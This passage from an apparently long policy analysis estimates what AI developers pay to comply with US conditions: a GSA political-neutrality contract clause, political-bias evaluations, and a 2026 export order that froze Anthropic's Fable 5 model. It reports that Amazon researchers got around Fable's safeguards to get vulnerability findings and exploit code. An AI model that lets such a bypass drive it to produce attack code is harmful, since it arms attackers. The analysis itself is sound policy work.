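This assumes that every agency ends its orders for cause and that the orders together are worth one year's sales. At the estimated 75% margin on Anthropic's discounted sales, the penalty could raise the first-year loss by a third. But the seller owes only reasonable removal costs, which may be far below the cap for a chatbot that runs in the cloud.

The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA also scheduled it for a November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that lasts until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. The rulemaking was still to come in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation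 Window* (Zava, 2026). No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model was politically biased.

### What developers changed

The clearest measurement of political bias comes from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), which tested the company's models for five kinds of bias. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists them as dismissing a user's view, amplifying it, offering the model's own opinion, covering an issue one-sidedly and needlessly refusing a political question. A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

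The order probably caused little of that improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 15 days after Trump signed it, which left almost no time to train the model differently. OpenAI describes the evaluation as a months-long effort based on its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec had included a truth-seeking principle since February 2025. The order may still have encouraged OpenAI to publish its results, because it made test results one way to satisfy the neutrality principle.

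The 30% figure also depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias, and OpenAI used one of its models to grade the responses. By the same measure, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any political bias. If government employees asked questions similar to those users', an agency sending a million requests a month would get fewer than 100 biased answers. A purchasing rule could therefore reduce bias only slightly, at least by OpenAI's definition.

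Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A developer could therefore report very little bias and still fail a test based on what users perceive.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, evaluates how evenly models handle pairs of political requests. Its appendix describes a check in which a second AI grader, GPT-5, scored 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as neutral. This is a practical problem for GSA's clause, which lets the government choose its own tests.

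OMB's memo, issued a month after Anthropic's evaluation, gives paired political prompts as an example of a bias test. Developers also already published the required usage policies, model cards and user guides, so a company could cooperate fully and write almost nothing new. GSA's March draft asked specifically for "existing commercial documentation".

The order complains about a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. This description matches Google's Gemini, which produced such images in February 2024. Public embarrassment led Google to suspend Gemini's ability to generate images of people that month, 17 months before the order.

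Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer government versions of their products, but they have presented these mainly as a way to meet security and data-handling needs. Anthropic's was in use by March 2025, before the order. There is no public evidence that any developer built a separate version or retrained its main model to meet the neutrality rule. A developer could have done either without announcing it, and no published test compares what government users received before and after the rule.

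### When a condition reaches training

A developer can respond to a condition on model behavior with paperwork, a new system prompt, a government-only version or a retrained main model. The costs below are invented for illustration. They assume that each employee costs $500,000 a year and that retraining delays a release by two weeks, at a cost of about $265 million based on the earlier estimate for Anthropic. The last column divides each cost by a 75% profit margin to give the federal sales that would justify complying if the only consequence of refusing were the certain loss of one year's federal sales.

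| Way to comply | Assumed work | Cost | Yearly federal sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Five people for a month | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |
| System prompt | Ten people for two months, including tests | $0.8 million | $1.1 million |
| Government-only version | 30 people for a year and $10 million of computing | $25 million | $33 million |
| Retraining the main model | A two-week delay for all customers | $265 million | $353 million |

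Even $353 million is only 0.44% of Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, and government agencies probably paid the company less than $46 million in 2025. Sales on that scale would easily have justified the paperwork and the system prompt, and perhaps a government-only version, but not delaying a release.

A profit-seeking developer will choose the cheapest way to pass the agency's checks. If the agency only reviews documents, the developer will supply only those. If the agency tests the product its employees use, a better system prompt may be enough. Hall and his coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, in ways that more users trusted. GSA's March draft provided for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a developer could have passed by changing the prompt for those users and leaving its public model as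 it was.

A purchasing condition affects how a developer trains its model when prompts and filters can't produce the required behavior, or when the buyer checks how the model was trained. It can also affect training because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. Software vendors saved money this way when they made one accessible product for everyone. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and adapting each one for the government costs $5 million, or $30 million a year in total. If the developer could build the same behavior into its main model for $20 million, it would save $10 million in the first year.

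That saving disappears if other customers dislike the change. At an 85% margin, losing 0.1% of its $81 billion in yearly sales would cut Anthropic's profit by about $69 million, and the separate version would be cheaper. Political neutrality should be fairly easy to include in a main model because many commercial customers want it too. A military version that rarely refuses requests is a better candidate for a separate product.

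### Safety conditions

The same ranking applies to conditions meant to make AI safer. Many are cheap, but the cheap ones often protect only the government or only produce information.

| Safety condition | Cheapest way to comply | Possible for government sales alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Paperwork | No, but publishing costs little |
| Give agencies safety test results | Paperwork | Yes |
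| Let the government test a model before agencies use it | Deliver it to agencies later | Yes |
| Let the government test a model before anyone uses it | Run the tests alongside the developer's own | No |
| Block dangerous requests | A filter on the government version | Yes, but the public version stays the same |
| Protect the weights from theft | Better security wherever the weights are stored | No, if all customers use the same weights |
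| Stop using a risky training method | Retraining | Only with a separately trained model |

A government-only version can fully solve the problem of biased answers in government offices. It does much less to prevent dangerous misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack would use the public version. Similarly, testing a model before agencies receive it protects those agencies but may happen weeks after the public release. To reduce the risk to everyone, the government would have to apply its condition to the developer's whole business, which usually costs the developer more.

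A developer can publish a safety framework with little effort, and several already do, but following it could be very expensive if that meant holding back a profitable model. An agency could write the framework's commitments into a contract, but the developer would then have a reason to weaken them before signing.

GSA's clause already includes a few safety conditions that place little burden on sellers. Sellers must report changes that weaken safety guardrails, and the government may run its own safety tests. The March draft also called for sellers to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. Zava reports that the final clause still combines access to successor models with testing by the buyer. An agency can use that access to find problems while the developer continues to sell the new model to everyone else.

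### Whether cheap conditions achieve much

The encouraging reading of the neutrality rule is that the government can get something from a developer even when it provides only a tiny share of the developer's revenue. A company will usually send an agency four documents to keep a few million dollars of sales. Those documents can also support later demands. Once a seller has told an agency how it tests for bias, officials can compare its answers with their own results, and the seller could lose the contract if an answer is false. FedRAMP's requirements also began as guidance.

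The less encouraging reading is that developers complied because the government asked for so little, and the evidence so far fits this better. The measured fall in bias came from work that began before the order, and most of the paperwork already existed. When GSA tried in June 2026 to make sellers guarantee neutrality, including in how developers trained their models, companies objected, and within four months GSA had weakened the requirement to "reasonable efforts". Some objections were about feasibility, since a reseller can't retrain someone else's model and there is no agreed test for neutrality. The change is therefore imperfect evidence of how developers would respond to a clearer demand, such as a fixed set of safety tests they could run themselves.

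## The cost of a release restriction in the 2026 export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than purchasing power, to force a developer to hold back a model, something the neutrality rule never did. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, and Fable stayed offline for about 18 days. The episode gives a rough idea of K, the compliance cost, for a condition that changes a release.

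### The order and its legal basis

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

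Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter to Anthropic the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

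Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter cites two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either provision covers people who only use a model. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or source code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source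 code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, yet the rules don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the US as an export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but contested. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

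### The dispute over the danger

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

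Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

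Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments are the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but Anthropic's account makes it harder to see why a single gap justified a worldwide shutdown.

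The process also drew objections. According to S&P Global (2026), the State, Defense and Energy departments help review export license applications, but Commerce did not need their approval for the letter and did not seek an interagency review. Democrats on the committee complained about policy made through private letters to individual companies. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as numbered inventories that inspectors can track. Anthropic supports giving the government a power to block unsafe releases, but wants that power to come from a statute with a transparent and fair process.

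### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

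Anthropic describes broader commitments. It says it will give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic technical staff available during testing. It will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

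If Sacks is right that Anthropic first refused, the order changed the company's position within three weeks, which the threat to its defense business had failed to do in February. But Anthropic had objected on principle to the February demand that it delete its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, whereas blocking one more hacking technique fitted its existing policy. The fix was also cheap, because Anthropic could add a filter without retraining Fable. If 50 people costing $500,000 a year each had worked on it for the whole 18 days, their time would have cost about $1.2 million.

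### What the freeze cost

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the government could take similar action again. The Reuters account of it in Business Standard gives no figure for lost sales, but Anthropic's run-rate revenue in late May sets an upper limit. If the company had sold nothing at all for a week, it would have lost

$47 billion × 7/365 ≈ $0.90 billion

If all of Anthropic's sales had stopped for the 18 days, it would have lost $2.3 billion. The actual loss was much smaller because the order covered only two models, which had been on sale for three days. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, subscribers were also due to get Fable at no extra cost until June 22, so Anthropic would have earned little extra from them for more than half of the freeze.

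Many customers could use an older model in the meantime. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable's tier and $25 for Opus. A customer who sent the same work to Opus, and got answers of the same length, would still have paid half as much. If R is yearly revenue, t the length of the freeze in years, s the share of revenue that the restricted models would have brought in, and c the fraction of it that Anthropic keeps through other models, then

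Lost revenue = R × t × s × (1 − c)

The table sets c at 50% for the first three rows. The values of s are guesses, since Anthropic has not said how much Fable earned.

| Share of revenue from the restricted models | Lost in one week | Lost in 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23 million | $58 million |
| 20% | $90 million | $232 million |
| 50% | $225 million | $580 million |
| All revenue, with no substitutes | $901 million | $2.3 billion |

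At 20%, the freeze would have cost Anthropic about $13 million a day. The loss would have passed what government agencies probably paid Anthropic in 2025 (less than $46 million) by the fourth day, and the yearly value of the defense agreement's ceiling ($100 million) by the eighth. The full 18 days would have cost about two-thirds of the $346 million a year that federal agencies might pay under the new discount deal.

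So a short freeze on a new model costs roughly as much as losing a year of federal sales, and some of the sales missed during the freeze may only be postponed. A long restriction costs far more. The letter set no end date, and on the same assumptions a year without the models would have cost $4.7 billion, nearly 14 times the projected federal sales.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) also concluded that the freeze did little harm to sales. Its forecast of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion because fast-growing products such as the coding tool Claude Code ran mostly on models the order did not cover. It found more risk for investors. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted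 the order. Its estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. These are one forecaster's judgments, and Anthropic listed in November, about four weeks before the forecast's central date.

The restriction also created work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models and identify which foreign employees could access them. A business that had to do this once may be slower to build on the next new model. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought foreign customers might shift toward suppliers in their own countries and OpenAI might hesitate before its next release.

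A permanent safeguard can cost more than a short freeze. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says "carries real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the policy among the company's difficulties in the third quarter, alongside unpopular Opus models and strong competition. If the policy reduced that quarter's revenue by 1%, it cost about $170 million.

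### Cheaper conditions

Testing before a release costs little unless it delays the release. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. At $500,000 a year, an employee costs about $250 an hour, so 10,000 hours would cost $2.5 million. Anthropic would share that cost with the other testers' employers.

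Anthropic's own preparations were larger. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving them from other teams. It has not said how many people moved or how the moves affected their previous projects.

The next table compares several conditions with Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, which was about $5.4 million an hour. The workloads are illustrative assumptions.

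| Condition | Assumed work | Cost | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 10,000 hours at $250 | $2.5 million | 28 minutes |
| Writing a safety framework | Ten people for six months | $2.5 million | 28 minutes |
| Outside audit | 10,000 hours at $500 | $5 million | 56 minutes |
| Permanent team for government testing | 50 people for a year and $25 million of computing | $50 million | 9 hours |
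| Holding a release for 30 days | 20% of revenue affected, half of it kept | $386 million | 3 days |

Even at ten times the estimate, an audit would cost far less than a month's delay. The framework estimate covers only writing the framework, not following it.

Under the June executive order's 30 days of early access, a developer that runs the government's tests alongside its own bears roughly the cost in the table's first row. If it delays the release for those tests, the cost is roughly that in the last row. A purchasing condition could therefore ask for a lot of testing, and modest federal sales would cover the cost, as long as the condition didn't also delay the release.

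But such a condition would not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them after the launch. A requirement to fix problems found later would have been more useful.

### An order compared with a purchasing condition

Anthropic could have refused a purchasing condition and kept selling Fable to everyone except the government. Refusing in June 2026 would have cost it very little directly, because civilian agencies were paying $1 for Claude and the Defense Department had already dropped it. But Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the export order, which required a US license even for a chatbot subscription in London. The government could therefore demand a costly change without being a large customer.

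The order also gave officials bargaining power. Anthropic's commitments on standards and reporting went well beyond fixing the gap that Amazon had found. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. Tillipman expected agencies to make that path compulsory through their contracts, but the threat of an export order puts far more revenue at risk.

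A purchasing condition is easier to defend in court than the export order, which depended on an untested theory about what counts as an export. Even Judge Lin, in the defense dispute, accepted that the department could buy from someone else. Purchasing rules can also cover subjects that export law doesn't obviously reach, such as how a developer documents its training.

Speed is a weaker argument for using purchasing as leverage. An agency can add a term to its next contract without waiting for Congress, but GSA took seven months to get its AI clause from first draft into new contracts, while both models were offline within hours of Commerce's letter.

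Commerce acted quickly, but it had published no standard for when it would act. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing and still lost access to its customers, so other developers may doubt that cooperation will protect them. That doubt would raise their estimate of q in the inequality, the chance of being punished even after complying. Under a contract clause with a fixed set of tests and a deadline for repairs, a developer would know much more clearly how to avoid the penalty, but the penalty would be far smaller.
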